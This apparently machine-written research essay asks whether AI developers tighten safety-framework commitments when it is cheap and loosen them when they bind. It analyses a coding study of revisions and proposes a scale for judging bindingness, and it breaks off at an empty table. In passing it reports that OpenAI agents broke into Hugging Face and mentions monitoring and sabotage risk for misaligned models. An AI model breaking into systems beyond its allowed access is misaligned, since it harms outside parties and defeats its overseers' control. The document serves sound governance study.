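# Do AI developers tighten safety commitments where it is cheap and loosen them where they bind?

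## What safety frameworks promise, and the claim about how they change

A safety framework is an AI developer's published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Frameworks usually cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that accelerate AI research or escape human control. Developers handle lesser harms under other policies.

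Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, dates the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy to September 2023. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework followed in May 2024. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) counts twelve developers that published such documents after the AI Seoul Summit of 2024, an international meeting on AI safety. Seven of the twelve have since issued at least one new version. Anthropic has issued nine versions, xAI five and Google DeepMind four, while OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and the Korean company Naver have issued two each.

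### From a threshold to a consequence

Safety frameworks rely mainly on conditional promises, or if-then commitments, an idea that Zhu credits to the policy writer Holden Karnofsky. The developer promises that if a model reaches a certain level of dangerous ability, particular protections will be in place before work goes further. That level is called a capability threshold, and the protections are called safeguards. Some safeguards guard against misuse of a released model, for example by training it to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its use or checking who the user is. Others are security controls meant to prevent theft of the model's weights, the numerical parameters with which anyone could run a copy and strip out its protections.

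OpenAI's treatment of biological weapons shows how a framework connects thresholds, tests and safeguards. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives a novice (someone with basic technical training) meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests and sets in advance the scores that would indicate a model may have reached the threshold. It tests a version of the model that hardly ever refuses requests, to approximate what a determined attacker could extract. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, weighs the results against other evidence and can ask for slower work such as laboratory studies. If the group finds that the model has crossed the threshold, OpenAI must meet its High standard for security and for protection against misuse before releasing the model to outside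 users.

The next threshold up, "Critical", covers a model that could help an expert develop a novel threat comparable to the most dangerous known agents, or that could complete the full engineering of a biological threat without human intervention. If a model reaches this threshold, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

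Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) follows much the same plan but calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Google adds alert thresholds slightly below them, so that a model does not cross a level unnoticed between rounds of testing. The framework pairs the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons with "security level 2+", a grade based on a scale from RAND, an American research organisation. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 likewise required the company to adopt the stricter ASL-3 standard for security or for deployment once a model reached certain thresholds.

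Some of these promises are much firmer than others. Google can accept less than the recommended security for a model if it judges the existing level adequate, for instance because others protect similar models to the same level. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must then acknowledge the change publicly, judge that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and stay more protective than the rival. Its leadership can also decide on a release without the Safety Advisory Group, but the board can reverse that decision.

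Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. By their standard, a developer should commit to pausing if it cannot achieve the required safeguards. Most developers instead used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" to keep their discretion over significant steps, including pausing. Zhu therefore defines a commitment as any statement that ties the developer to a practice, at any strength from "must" to "may". This broad definition is useful because a developer can weaken a promise by replacing a stronger word with a weaker one.

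### A claim in two halves

Developers can revise the safety frameworks that constrain them. California and the European Union now attach some duties to revision, but the developer still writes the text. OpenAI (2026) has published a companion document on how its practices fit those laws. It calls its framework a living document, and the same leaders who decide on releases review proposed changes to it. Google expects its own framework to "evolve substantially". There are decent reasons to allow revision, since the science of testing models is young and many thresholds describe systems that nobody had built when the developer set them.

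A revision is a tightening if it adds a commitment, strengthens or broadens an existing one, or makes it apply earlier. It is a loosening if it weakens, narrows or removes a commitment, or moves it out of the framework. Among changes to existing commitments, Zhu found about three loosenings for every tightening. That ratio doesn't measure whether the loosenings mattered, since a developer might have dropped a dozen obsolete promises and kept the one that constrained it. A more specific claim is that developers tighten commitments where doing so demands little of them and loosen commitments that constrain them.

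One half of the claim is that developers strengthen safety commitments when doing so demands little beyond what they already do or are legally required to do. For example, a new promise to run a test that staff already run adds almost no burden.

The loosening half of the claim is that developers weaken commitments where they bind. A commitment binds if leaving it unchanged would have forced the developer to act differently at the time of the revision or soon after. Most commitments have slack most of the time, meaning the developer can meet them without changing what it is already doing or about to do. For example, a rule that a company must secure its models against foreign intelligence services once the models reach a certain capability has plenty of slack while that capability is far off, but none if the next model has it and the security work is unfinished.

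| Direction of the change | Little at stake | Much at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Tightening | Added cost is low: the new duty matches existing practice, a legal duty or a distant risk. *Fits the tightening half.* | Added cost is high: the new duty brings real expense, delay or a narrower release. *Counts against the tightening half.* |
| Loosening | The commitment had slack: its removal frees the developer from nothing it was about to face. *Counts against the loosening half.* | The commitment was binding: its removal spares the developer a delay, an expense or a pause. *Fits the loosening half.* |

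Either half of the claim can be true without the other. A company might pad its framework with easy additions and still keep every old promise when doing so becomes difficult. Another might adopt demanding new safeguards in one area while dropping a security requirement it was about to miss in another. Because both halves describe tendencies, a single counterexample would not refute either. A substantial number would, as would a few in which the developers under the most pressure took on or kept very demanding commitments.

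The table lists only revisions, so it also omits binding commitments that developers obeyed and left unchanged despite a real burden. Those commitments are evidence against the claim that developers loosen commitments where they bind. And if most commitments are slack, most loosenings may involve slack commitments even if developers loosen binding ones at a far higher rate. A better test would compare the share of binding commitments that developers loosened with the share of other commitments that they loosened. No published study is known to have made this comparison. Zhu coded the direction of each change and whether the developer's own account disclosed it, but not how burdensome the change was or whether the commitment was binding.

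The pattern is plausible because a promise is easiest to make before it constrains anything. When OpenAI undertook in April 2025 to halt development at a Critical threshold, it had no model near one, and it wrote in the same document that it expected to update the framework before it did. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an upcoming model. By 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold. A threshold is live when the developer has reached it, cannot rule out having reached it, or expects its next models to reach it. Applying a live threshold can take money and time. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledged that the company's newer safety requirements slow its releases, and Google weighs "costs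 to innovation" when it recommends security levels. A developer that faces these burdens while its rivals do not has a motive to soften the text, and that motive was much weaker when it made the promise. But the motive does not prove that developers loosen their commitments, because an approaching threshold also brings new information about the danger and closer public attention, either of which could push a developer to tighten them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that OpenAI was revising the framework with Astra close to the threshold, but the timing alone does not show whether the revision would tighten or loosen it.

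### Text, practice and interpretation

The claim is about published text. A developer can change what it does, or how it interprets the text, without changing the wording.

Changes to a framework's text are the easiest to observe, because a reader can compare the two versions without knowing what the company did in practice. In May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote on which attackers its ASL-3 security standard had to keep out. The earlier wording explicitly exempted only highly sophisticated state-controlled insiders from the standard. The new wording exempted both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders, so the standard covered fewer attackers.

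Developers often change their practice before they change their written frameworks. Anthropic's policy required a written case on the risks of misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developer did not intend, once a model crossed a threshold for automating AI research. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it. Anthropic published a report on the model's capacity for sabotage anyway, because it had promised such reports when it launched the previous model and found the threshold increasingly hard to rule out. OpenAI went further outside its Preparedness Framework that year, in ways that a comparison of the framework's versions would miss. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July, OpenAI cut frontier training off from the live internet and extended monitoring to every internal deployment in which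 models use tools. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, argued that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. The company was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

Google could also weaken its practice without editing its framework, because it can judge a lower level of security adequate. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their scores are limited because documented commitments may not reflect what a company does.

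Interpretation is the hardest of these to judge. In 2024 Anthropic replaced the placeholder tasks that its policy named for testing a model's autonomy. It later conceded that the policy could be read as requiring it to revise the text as well, and it clarified the wording in the next version. Version 3.0 set a threshold at AI compressing two years of progress into one. Readers could take that to mean twice the rate of overall progress in AI capabilities or twice the productivity of researchers. In version 3.1 Anthropic settled on overall progress and described the edit as a clarification that did not significantly change the substance. Doubling researchers' productivity would probably not double overall progress, which also depends on computing power, so a productivity threshold would be reached sooner. The edit would therefore be a loosening only for readers who had understood the threshold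 to be about productivity.

OpenAI's Critical threshold raises a similar difficulty. OpenAI must halt until it has "specified" adequate safeguards, which on a narrow reading means only writing a standard down. Elsewhere, the document requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development, so they have to work. The difference had no practical effect in 2025, but it could affect whether a training run continues once a model reaches the threshold.

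### What a reader can rely on

Regulators, investors, companies that build on AI models and members of the public all read frameworks as forecasts of what a developer will do. If both halves of the claim hold, a developer's promises would be reliable while the danger is remote but lose that reliability as it approaches, when people need them most. A government that had left a risk to voluntary commitments might discover this only after a dangerous model had been built.

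If only the tightening half of the claim is true, readers can trust old promises but should give developers little credit for new ones as progress. If only the loosening half is true, the additions are worth having, but readers should ask whether the next model will make each existing commitment hard to keep. If both halves are false, critics who treat the frameworks as disposable are wrong, and the remaining concern is whether developers comply. The way frameworks change also matters to auditors. As Zhu points out, an auditor who checks a company only against its current text accepts every unnoticed change as the new baseline, and can certify full compliance with a promise that used to be much stronger.

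## Assembling the record and coding the direction of each change

Testing the claim means comparing each promise with its earlier wording, which developers do not always keep online. The first step is therefore to collect every published version of every framework, along with whatever each developer wrote about its revisions. METR's *Published company policies* is a good place to begin. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, indexes the frameworks there, including Anthropic's nine versions from 1.0 to 3.4. Zhu built a larger corpus that also holds companion documents and the developers' revision accounts, which are their published statements of what a revision changed. Some files came from the developers' sites and others from the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. Zhu published a hash of each file, a short fingerprint of its contents, so that anyone can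 check whether another copy is identical.

The hashes matter because developers sometimes replace the file behind a link without changing the version number. Zhu found nine such replacements and judged two of them material. Most were trivial, such as a Google DeepMind replacement that corrected the spelling of a contributor's surname and a Microsoft one that fixed badly rendered text. But Meta published version 1.1 of its framework in February 2025, and by late March a different file with the same number had a narrower scope. Meta had cut a few words from the scope statement, so the framework no longer covered models that match the frontier, only those that exceed it. Archived copies expose such replacements afterwards, and regular monitoring, such as the AI Policy Watchtower run by the nonprofit Midas Project, can catch them sooner.

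Developers also move promises from their frameworks into other documents, which looks like deletion if you read only the framework. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, issued in February 2026, no longer contained its commitments on security audits, but Zhu found similar language in a companion document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic no longer offered the first three versions of that companion when Zhu collected the files. The only available copy dated from July, five months after the move, so the surviving texts don't show whether the audit commitments were in force in between.

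### From sentences to codes

Zhu's unit of analysis is the commitment, defined as a sentence whose grammatical subject is the developer or a named role within it, and whose verb promises something or describes a current practice. Conditional promises count, but definitions, descriptions of risks and reports of past tests do not. Zhu considered counting every edit, but that would have mixed rewordings with real changes. Counting only shifts from stronger to weaker verbs would have missed most of the real changes.

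For each commitment in the earlier version, the coder looks for the passage in the later version that governs the same thing, even if the developer has moved or reworded it. The coder then looks for commitments in the later version that have no counterpart in the earlier one, and assigns every row one of six codes.

| Code | What the coder finds in the later version | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Retained | The same commitment, with no material change | None |
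| Strengthened | A commitment more demanding in at least one respect and less demanding in none | Tightening |
| Weakened | A commitment less demanding in at least one respect | Loosening |
| Removed | No counterpart | Loosening |
| Relocated | No counterpart among the commitments, but one in a companion document or a list of recommendations | Loosening |
| Added | A commitment with no predecessor | Tightening |

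A change is material if it alters at least one of six features:

- the scope of the commitment, as when Meta narrowed the range of models that its framework covers;
- the threshold or trigger, as when Google DeepMind deleted the figure "2x" from its description of how far a model must speed up AI research;
- the actor, as when xAI stopped promising that outsiders would test its safeguards;
- the strength of the obligation, on a scale that runs down from "will" through "aim to" and "may" to "encourage";
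- how much the developer will disclose, and to whom;
- the consequence of a test result, as when Meta replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations".

Matching old commitments to new ones takes judgement. OpenAI's 2023 framework promised to keep enabling external research and government access to its models. Zhu first coded that promise as removed and later as weakened, because a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation in the 2025 version could be read as its successor. Both codes are loosenings, so the direction stayed the same. In other cases, matching affects the number of changes recorded. Anthropic's policy used to require a full assessment once a model had become markedly more capable or six months of improvements had accumulated. Version 3.0 has no such trigger but requires a Risk Report every three to six months. Zhu treats the reports as the trigger's weakened successor.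 A coder who saw no link would have recorded two changes, a removal and an addition, instead of one.

### Three loosenings for every strengthening

Five of the twelve developers (Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and NVIDIA) have never issued a second version, so the evidence on direction comes from the other seven. Zhu traced twelve version pairs from these seven in a coding sheet of 710 rows. Each row is one commitment in one pair, so a commitment that lasted through all five versions of xAI's framework appears four times. Zhu counts 306 material changes to existing commitments, of which 230 (75%, 95% confidence interval 70 to 80) weaken, remove or relocate the commitment. The table below gives Zhu's counts for each pair, and the percentages are calculated from those counts.

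| Version pair (date of the later version) | Commitments in earlier version | Loosened | Strengthened | Added | Loosenings among changes to existing commitments | Loosenings among all changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 (Oct 2024) | 73 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 82% | 59% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 (Feb 2026) | 69 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 93% | 65% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 (Apr 2025) | 41 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 94% | 71% |
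| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 (Sep 2025) | 33 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 71% | 53% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 (Apr 2026) | 39 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 38% | 22% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 (Apr 2026) | 49 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 46% | 14% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 version (Feb 2026) | 40 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 69% | 43% |
| Naver 2024 version to 2.0 (Jul 2026) | 17 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 73% | 46% |
| xAI, first to second draft (Feb 2025) | 42 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
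| xAI, second draft to first full version (Aug 2025) | 42 | 17 | 10 | 7 | 63% | 50% |
| xAI, Aug to Dec 2025 | 43 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 25% | 11% |
| xAI, Dec 2025 to Jun 2026 | 48 | 24 | 10 | 10 | 71% | 55% |
| All pairs | 536 | 230 | 77 | 173 | 75% | 48% |

The loosenings and strengthenings in the table sum to 307, one more than the total Zhu states. The discrepancy comes from Google DeepMind's revision from 2.0 to 3.0, for which Zhu gives 24 such changes in one place and 23 in another. The extra change does not affect the overall share.

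Loosenings outnumber strengthenings in nine of the twelve pairs. The exceptions are Google DeepMind's latest revision, Meta's, and an xAI revision with only four changes to existing commitments. Anthropic's two revisions account for 103 of the 230 loosenings, partly because Anthropic had the most commitments to lose. Zhu recalculated the share leaving out one developer at a time, and it stayed between 67% and 78%.

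Some revisions strengthen a commitment in one respect and weaken it in another. Google DeepMind, for instance, extended a safety review from general releases to all external ones, but in the same passage replaced the "corporate governance body" that had to approve the evidence with a vaguer "governance function". Zhu codes all 54 of these mixed changes as weakened, which raises the share of weakened changes. Zhu reports that the share falls to 70% without them. Even if all 54 were counted as strengthened, it would be 58%.

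The first column, unlike the 75%, gives a baseline for judging how developers treat binding commitments. Of the 536 commitments in the earlier versions, developers loosened 43% at the next revision, strengthened 14%, and left the other 43% materially unchanged. If they had loosened two in five binding commitments, the rate would be no higher than for commitments in general. The baseline also varies by revision, from 2% in two of xAI's to 81% in Anthropic's revision to version 3.0. A revision that loosens four in five commitments will loosen most of the binding ones even if the developer did not target them. Binding commitments therefore have to be compared with others in the same revision.

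### What additions do to the balance

The 75% excludes new commitments, since only a commitment with an earlier text can get weaker or stronger. But new commitments are also tightenings, and the 173 that Zhu found, added to the 77 strengthenings, make 250 tightenings, or 52% of all 480 material changes. The same coding therefore supports both the claim that developers weaken existing commitments three times as often as they strengthen them and the claim that most changes tighten the frameworks.

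Tightenings outnumber loosenings only if Meta is included. Its 2026 revision supplies 57 of the additions, and without Meta, loosenings lead by 219 to 180. Additions are also harder to count consistently than losses. A company that describes a new procedure in ten sentences gets ten additions, while one that describes it more briefly might get two. Naver's 2024 framework is public in English only as a summary page, so some of its nine additions may already have been in the fuller text. A coder who misses that a new promise replaces an old one will also count an addition where another coder would not, as with Anthropic's Risk Reports.

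Reporting both shares is better than netting one number against the other, because the two halves of the claim need different evidence. The loosening half concerns promises that already exist. If a company drops its commitment to pause, twenty new commitments about reporting do not restore it, so the denominator for loosening should exclude additions. But additions make up 173 of the 250 tightenings, and excluding them from the tightening half would discard about seven tenths of the evidence on whether developers tighten commitments where doing so demands little of them.

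### Why revision accounts mislead

Zhu tested how much a researcher would miss by building the dataset from the developers' own revision accounts, which would be faster than tracing 536 commitments by hand. A change counts as announced if someone who read only the account would know that the commitment had changed and in which direction. It is partially announced if the account names the commitment or its class without giving the direction or substance of the change. Otherwise it is silent. Zhu's strict standard treats partial announcements as silent, while the lenient one treats them as disclosed.

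Developers published an account of what changed for eight of the twelve pairs, which contain 392 material changes. The accounts omit 252 of these changes (64%) under the strict standard and 118 (30%) under the lenient one. xAI published no account for any of its revisions, so a dataset built from developers' accounts would miss another 88 changes.

Under the strict standard, 74% of removals and 70% of loosenings are silent, compared with 62% of additions and 52% of strengthenings. Loosenings are silent more often than strengthenings in seven of the eight pairs; the exception is Anthropic's first revision. A standard significance test suggests that this gap is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.022), but the test assumes that all changes are independent, and changes in the same revision are not.

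Zhu's counts also show how much the omissions would distort a count of direction. In the eight pairs, the accounts fully announce 57 loosenings, 26 strengthenings and 57 additions. A researcher who relied on them would conclude that 69% of changes to existing commitments were loosenings, but the figure from the texts is 78%. If additions are included, loosenings are 41% of the changes in the accounts and 48% in the texts. The accounts therefore make the developers look somewhat better, though most of the announced changes to existing commitments are still loosenings. The larger loss is in coverage, since the accounts fully announce only 140 of the 392 changes.

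Under the lenient standard, the gap between loosenings and strengthenings disappears. Developers mention the area of a commitment about as often when they loosen it as when they strengthen it, but they are less likely to state the direction of the change when they loosen it. In its changelog, for example, Microsoft described moving from a review every six months to one at least every twelve as "adjusting the update cadence" of its framework. Google DeepMind announced that it had sharpened its capability levels in the same revision that removed the "2x" from its research threshold. Zhu draws no conclusion about motive, and notes that the staff who write changelogs may simply be promoting the new measures.

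Zhu found that silence falls as an account includes more separate items, and that the account's length in words matters much less, though eight pairs are too few to measure either relation precisely. In its account of version 3.0, Anthropic explains at length why it loosened its unilateral commitments, but 58 of the revision's 86 material changes are silent under the strict standard. California requires a large developer to publish a justification within thirty days of a material change, and the EU's code of practice asks signatories for a changelog that states how and why the framework changed. A company can satisfy both without listing each commitment it altered.

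Redlines, which mark every edit to a text, come closest to a complete record of changes, and among these developers only Anthropic publishes them. Readers still have to code the direction of each change themselves. Zhu traced Anthropic's revision from version 3.0 to 3.1 and reduced fifteen marked passages to five material changes. For two of the five, Anthropic published nothing that showed whether the commitment had been tightened or loosened.

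### How much weight the codes can bear

Claude, Anthropic's language model, did much of the coding. It assisted with the first pass, and Zhu then ruled individually on 244 of the 710 rows and accepted the other 466 after checking a sample of 45, which led to one change. Claude then coded the whole list three more times without seeing the earlier codes. Zhu re-examined the 249 rows on which any of these runs differed, had fresh copies of the model code those rows blind, and ruled again where the codes differed. These steps lowered the loosening share only from 77% to 75%.

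The direction of each change is the most dependable part of the result. Two further Claude models coded a sample of fifty rows, and their outcome codes agreed with Zhu's at a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement was only about 0.6 on whether a change was announced, partially announced or silent, which is below the level usually required for even tentative conclusions. The two models also found somewhat fewer loosenings than Zhu did, at 77% and 78% against 85%.

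These checks show that different readers can apply Zhu's rules consistently, but they are weaker evidence that the rules give the right answer. No human other than Zhu coded any of the rows. Every model coder was a version of Claude, so an error common to Claude models would pass through all the checks. Anthropic, which develops Claude, also made nearly half the loosenings in the corpus. Of the eleven worked examples that anchored the coding, ten illustrate loosenings, one illustrates a change that is not material, and none illustrates a strengthening, which may have primed the coders to notice loosenings. The most useful addition to the study would be a second human coder working from a balanced set of examples.

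Zhu took some of those examples from Stelling and colleagues, whose method offers a partial cross-check. They scored each framework, giving a quotation and a reason for every score, and examined how scores changed when a revision made a commitment weaker or less specific. They too concluded that some commitments had weakened without clear justification, though the shared examples mean that the two studies' agreement is not fully independent. Scoring against fixed criteria can distinguish the loss of a valuable commitment from the loss of a trivial one, whereas Zhu's tracing counts each as one row. But scoring misses any change outside the 65 criteria. And because Stelling and colleagues picked out instances of weakening, their comparison cannot show how common weakening is relative to strengthening.

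The missing pairs are a more serious problem for testing the claim. The seven developers' versions form nineteen consecutive pairs, and Zhu's totals cover twelve. The other seven are Google DeepMind's first revision, from 1.0 to 2.0, and six of Anthropic's eight. Zhu skipped Anthropic's redlined revisions because a redline discloses every change. That makes sense for a study of disclosure, but testing this claim also requires knowing the direction of those changes. One of the untraced pairs is Anthropic 2.1 to 2.2, in which the company narrowed the ASL-3 security standard in May 2025. Zhu did trace one redlined revision separately, from 3.0 to 3.1. Of 61 commitments, 56 were unchanged, four were weakened and one was added. If the other redlined revisions were similar, including them would barely change the 75% figure, but a single change in a short revision can matter more to the claim than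 dozens in a long one.

Zhu's coding sheet also assigns each commitment to a category, such as security, governance or the consequence of a test result. The paper reports how often changes in each category were silent, but not their direction. Anyone with the sheet could compare direction across categories to see, for instance, whether developers loosened security commitments more often than governance ones. The sheet has no codes for cost or for whether a commitment was binding. Adding them would require evidence beyond the frameworks about the developer's models, security work and release plans at the time of the revision.

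## Deciding whether a commitment was binding when it changed

To judge whether a commitment was binding when a developer revised it, a researcher has to estimate its slack, the gap between what it required and what the developer was already doing or about to do.

Some commitments have one obvious measure of slack. If a framework requires tests every three months and staff finish them every two, the developer has a month of slack. Slack is harder to measure for conditional commitments, because the capability may be far off or the safeguards may already exist. Suppose a developer expects to have a model at the threshold and ready for release in *t* months, and on its current plans the required safeguards will be ready in *s* months. Its slack is *t* − *s*. If the model is ten months away and the safeguards are four, the slack is six months. If the model is two months away and the safeguards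 are five, the slack is minus three months. The commitment then binds, because the developer must delay the model, speed up work on the safeguards or change the commitment's text.

Outsiders seldom know either number, but developers publish clues. Anthropic's web page on its framework, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), includes an October 2024 description of the safeguards planned for its ASL-3 standard. Anthropic was still building the protections against misuse, such as classifiers that screen prompts and answers in real time. Many of the planned security controls were already in place, but Anthropic did not say which were missing. Google writes that its overall security may commonly exceed the levels its framework recommends. That would be slack, but readers can't measure it without knowing which level protects which model.

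### What loan covenants show

Economists have studied a similar problem in bank lending. A covenant is a condition in a loan contract, such as a requirement that the borrower's debt stay below a set multiple of its earnings. A borrower that breaks a covenant is in technical default, and the lender may demand early repayment or cancel unused credit. Researchers can often measure slack, meaning how far the borrower is from the limit, because both the limit and the borrower's accounts are numerical.

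Denis and Wang (2014), in *Debt covenant renegotiations and creditor control rights*, examined a large sample of private debt renegotiations from 1996 to 2011. They found that borrowers and lenders often changed covenants that the borrower had not broken. These changes were large, and most relaxed a limit. They depended on how far the borrower was from the limit and on its operating conditions and prospects. The new terms were strongly associated with the borrower's later investment and financing.

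These results suggest that one can test whether an old limit was binding by checking whether the borrower's debt after the change would have broken it. If so, the borrower used the extra room that the change gave it. The equivalent test for a safety framework is whether the developer's next releases would have breached the old text.

Covenant research also shows why a study of revisions can't start from the revisions alone. Roberts and Sufi (2009), in *Renegotiation of financial contracts*, followed 1,000 loans to listed American companies through the borrowers' regulatory filings. Borrowers and lenders renegotiated over 90% of the loans that ran for more than a year, but fewer than 18% of the renegotiations were linked to a broken covenant or a missed payment. Roberts and Sufi recorded only changes to the amount, interest or length of a loan, so they missed changes to covenants alone. Roberts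 (2014), in *The Role of Dynamic Renegotiation and Asymmetric Information in Financial Contracting*, included those changes in a sample of 1,773 renegotiations of 501 loans, and 46% of the renegotiations changed only covenants. Fewer than 28% of all renegotiations followed or anticipated a violation, yet more than 75% of violations led to a renegotiation.

The 75% shows that broken limits matter a great deal. Loans also change for many other reasons, so the 28% alone could make broken limits seem unimportant. Framework revisions could follow the same pattern. The 28% also understates how often covenants bind. Roberts found that most covenant changes came from borrowers who wanted to alter their investments, operations or financing. A borrower that needs permission to buy a competitor is constrained even if its accounts are far from a violation. Similarly, a safety commitment can block a plan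 that nobody outside the company knows about.

Researchers disagree about whether changes to debt covenants usually tighten or loosen them. Luneva (2025), in *Explaining Debt Covenant Amendments*, collected covenant changes by hand for a random sample of American companies and found that amendments were more likely to tighten a limit than to loosen it. In 42.6% of cases, the borrower had not violated any covenant. Luneva separates lasting amendments from short-term waivers, while earlier studies, including Denis and Wang's, combined them. Because a waiver suspends a limit, counting waivers makes renegotiation look more like loosening. Researchers coding changes to safety frameworks should likewise record whether a developer changed a rule for good or made an exception for one model.

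Luneva explains the amendments with a model in which lenders and borrowers rewrite a covenant when new information shows that the original limit would give control to the wrong party. Weak and strong borrowers are about equally likely to amend, because new information prompts the change and poor finances alone do not. A developer might likewise loosen a binding commitment because it has learned that the commitment was badly designed. The breach test would show that the commitment was binding, but not whether the developer loosened it because of what it had learned or because it was under pressure.

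Wang found in *Two essays on financial contracting* that loans with more restrictive covenants at the start were more likely to end in violations and renegotiations. If developers behave similarly, a company that made demanding promises early will have more binding commitments to loosen than one that promised little. Counting loosened promises would make the more ambitious company look worse, so a researcher should compare the share of binding commitments that each company loosened.

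The comparison with lending fails most seriously on consent, because a borrower can't relax a covenant alone. As Roberts and Sufi explain, minor amendments to a loan from several lenders usually need the consent of a majority of them, major ones often need the consent of all, and almost every amendment carries a fee. Both sides must therefore prefer the new terms. A lender can also use a violation to demand something in return. Borrowers had broken a covenant in the previous year in 21% of the renegotiations that left them with worse terms, and in 5% of those that gave them better terms.

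A developer can rewrite its framework without asking the people it protects, and owes them nothing in exchange. A lender's agreement to relax a covenant is some evidence that the old limit was too tight, but when a developer relaxes a safety commitment, a reader has only the developer's reasons to go on. We can therefore take a method from the covenant findings, but we can't use them to predict how often developers loosen commitments that bind.

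### Four kinds of evidence and a scale

Four kinds of public evidence can help show whether a commitment was binding. The strongest is a known release or practice that would have breached the old text. Using this evidence doesn't require forecasting what the developer's models will do or guessing at motives, but it is hard to apply to vague wording such as "appropriate safeguards".

A developer's own declaration that a model has reached the relevant threshold, or that it cannot rule this out, is weaker evidence. It shows that the threshold was a current concern when the text changed. It doesn't show that the safeguards weren't ready, and a company whose safeguards are ready can cross a threshold without delay.

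The timing of releases is weaker evidence still. If a developer released a model within, say, 90 days of the revision, and the old commitment would have applied to that model, the commitment might have got in the way. A promise of outside evaluation before release would apply to any new frontier model, but a promise about cyber safeguards would apply only to one with strong hacking abilities. The 90-day window is arbitrary, so a researcher should also report the results for 30 and 180 days.

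The weakest evidence is a developer's own statement that the commitment would soon constrain it. Developers may exaggerate the burden to justify a revision, or leave it unmentioned if they expect criticism.

A scale from 0 to 3 can combine these kinds of evidence. It is a proposal, and no published study is known to have used it.

| Score | Meaning | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Slack | The developer already met the requirement, or its models were clearly below the threshold and it expected them to stay there |
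| 1 | Possibly binding | A release within the window, or a statement by the developer, but not both |
| 2 | Probably binding | The developer had declared the threshold reached or not ruled out, or a release and a statement point the same way |
| 3 | Binding | A known release or practice would have breached the old text, or the developer delayed or stopped something in order to comply |
| Unknown | Too little evidence | None of the above |

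A commitment scores 0 if there is evidence that the developer already met the requirement, regardless of everything else. If evidence is missing, the score is "unknown", because otherwise the most secretive developers would appear to have the most slack. The second route to a 3 covers commitments that developers kept. A company that holds a model back to finish its safeguards doesn't breach the text, so a test that looked only for breaches would miss the commitment that constrained the company most.

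A researcher has to score all 536 commitments in the earlier versions of Zhu's pairs, including those that developers did not change. Coders should see the old wording and the date of the revision but not the new wording, because someone who knows that a company weakened a promise may look harder for signs that it was inconvenient. At least two people should score each commitment independently, because this takes more judgement than deciding whether a company had announced a change, and Zhu's coders agreed only moderately about that.

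### One invented case, step by step

Imagine a developer called Larkspur. Its framework promises that it will not release a model that has reached its cyber threshold until an outside firm has audited the security of the model's weights. On 1 June Larkspur changes the promise, and now "aims to" commission an audit within a year of release. The public record contains three other facts:

- In April, Larkspur wrote in the safety report for its fourth model that it could not rule out the cyber threshold.
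- On 10 July it released its fifth model and stated that the model had reached the threshold.
- The outside firm finished its audit in November.

The coder first splits the old promise into a trigger (a model at the cyber threshold), a duty (an outside audit) and a deadline (before release). The coder then checks whether the trigger was active on 1 June. It was, because Larkspur had been unable since April to rule out that a model was at the threshold. Finally, the coder checks whether Larkspur had already met its duty, and finds no audit. On the evidence available on the day of the revision, the commitment scores 2.

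Later evidence raises the score to 3. Larkspur's release of its fifth model on 10 July would have breached the old wording, because the audit was still four months away. The coder should record both scores, as the section on errors below explains.

If the outside firm had finished in May, the commitment would score 0, even with the same threshold, release and revision. If Larkspur had kept the old wording and postponed the model until November to comply, the commitment would still score 3, as a binding promise that the developer kept.

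A real change at Anthropic scores a 3 on similar grounds. The first version of its policy required evaluations every three months. In October 2024 the company disclosed that its latest round had finished three days late, and the new version extended the interval to six months. Anthropic said that the extra days had improved the tests and that a longer interval would avoid rushed work. The company may well be right. A score of 3 means only that the old rule conflicted with what the company was doing, in this case by three days.

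Anthropic disclosed other shortfalls at the same time. It had not designed its tests in one area to establish the "6x scaling buffer", a safety margin for larger models that the old policy mentioned. The company said its techniques could not yet give confident predictions of that kind, and it noted the problem in the new policy. Some tests had also left out basic methods for drawing out a model's full abilities, and Anthropic responded by tracking those gaps systematically. Admitted shortfalls like these are among the best evidence a coder can get, because they show where a company's practice already differed from its written policy.

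### When thresholds became live

A coder also needs the dates on which developers declared that thresholds were live. The table below lists the main declarations from May 2025 to September 2026, along with near misses, which help to date when a commitment might have begun to bind.

| Date | Developer | Threshold | What the developer declared |
|---|---|---|---|
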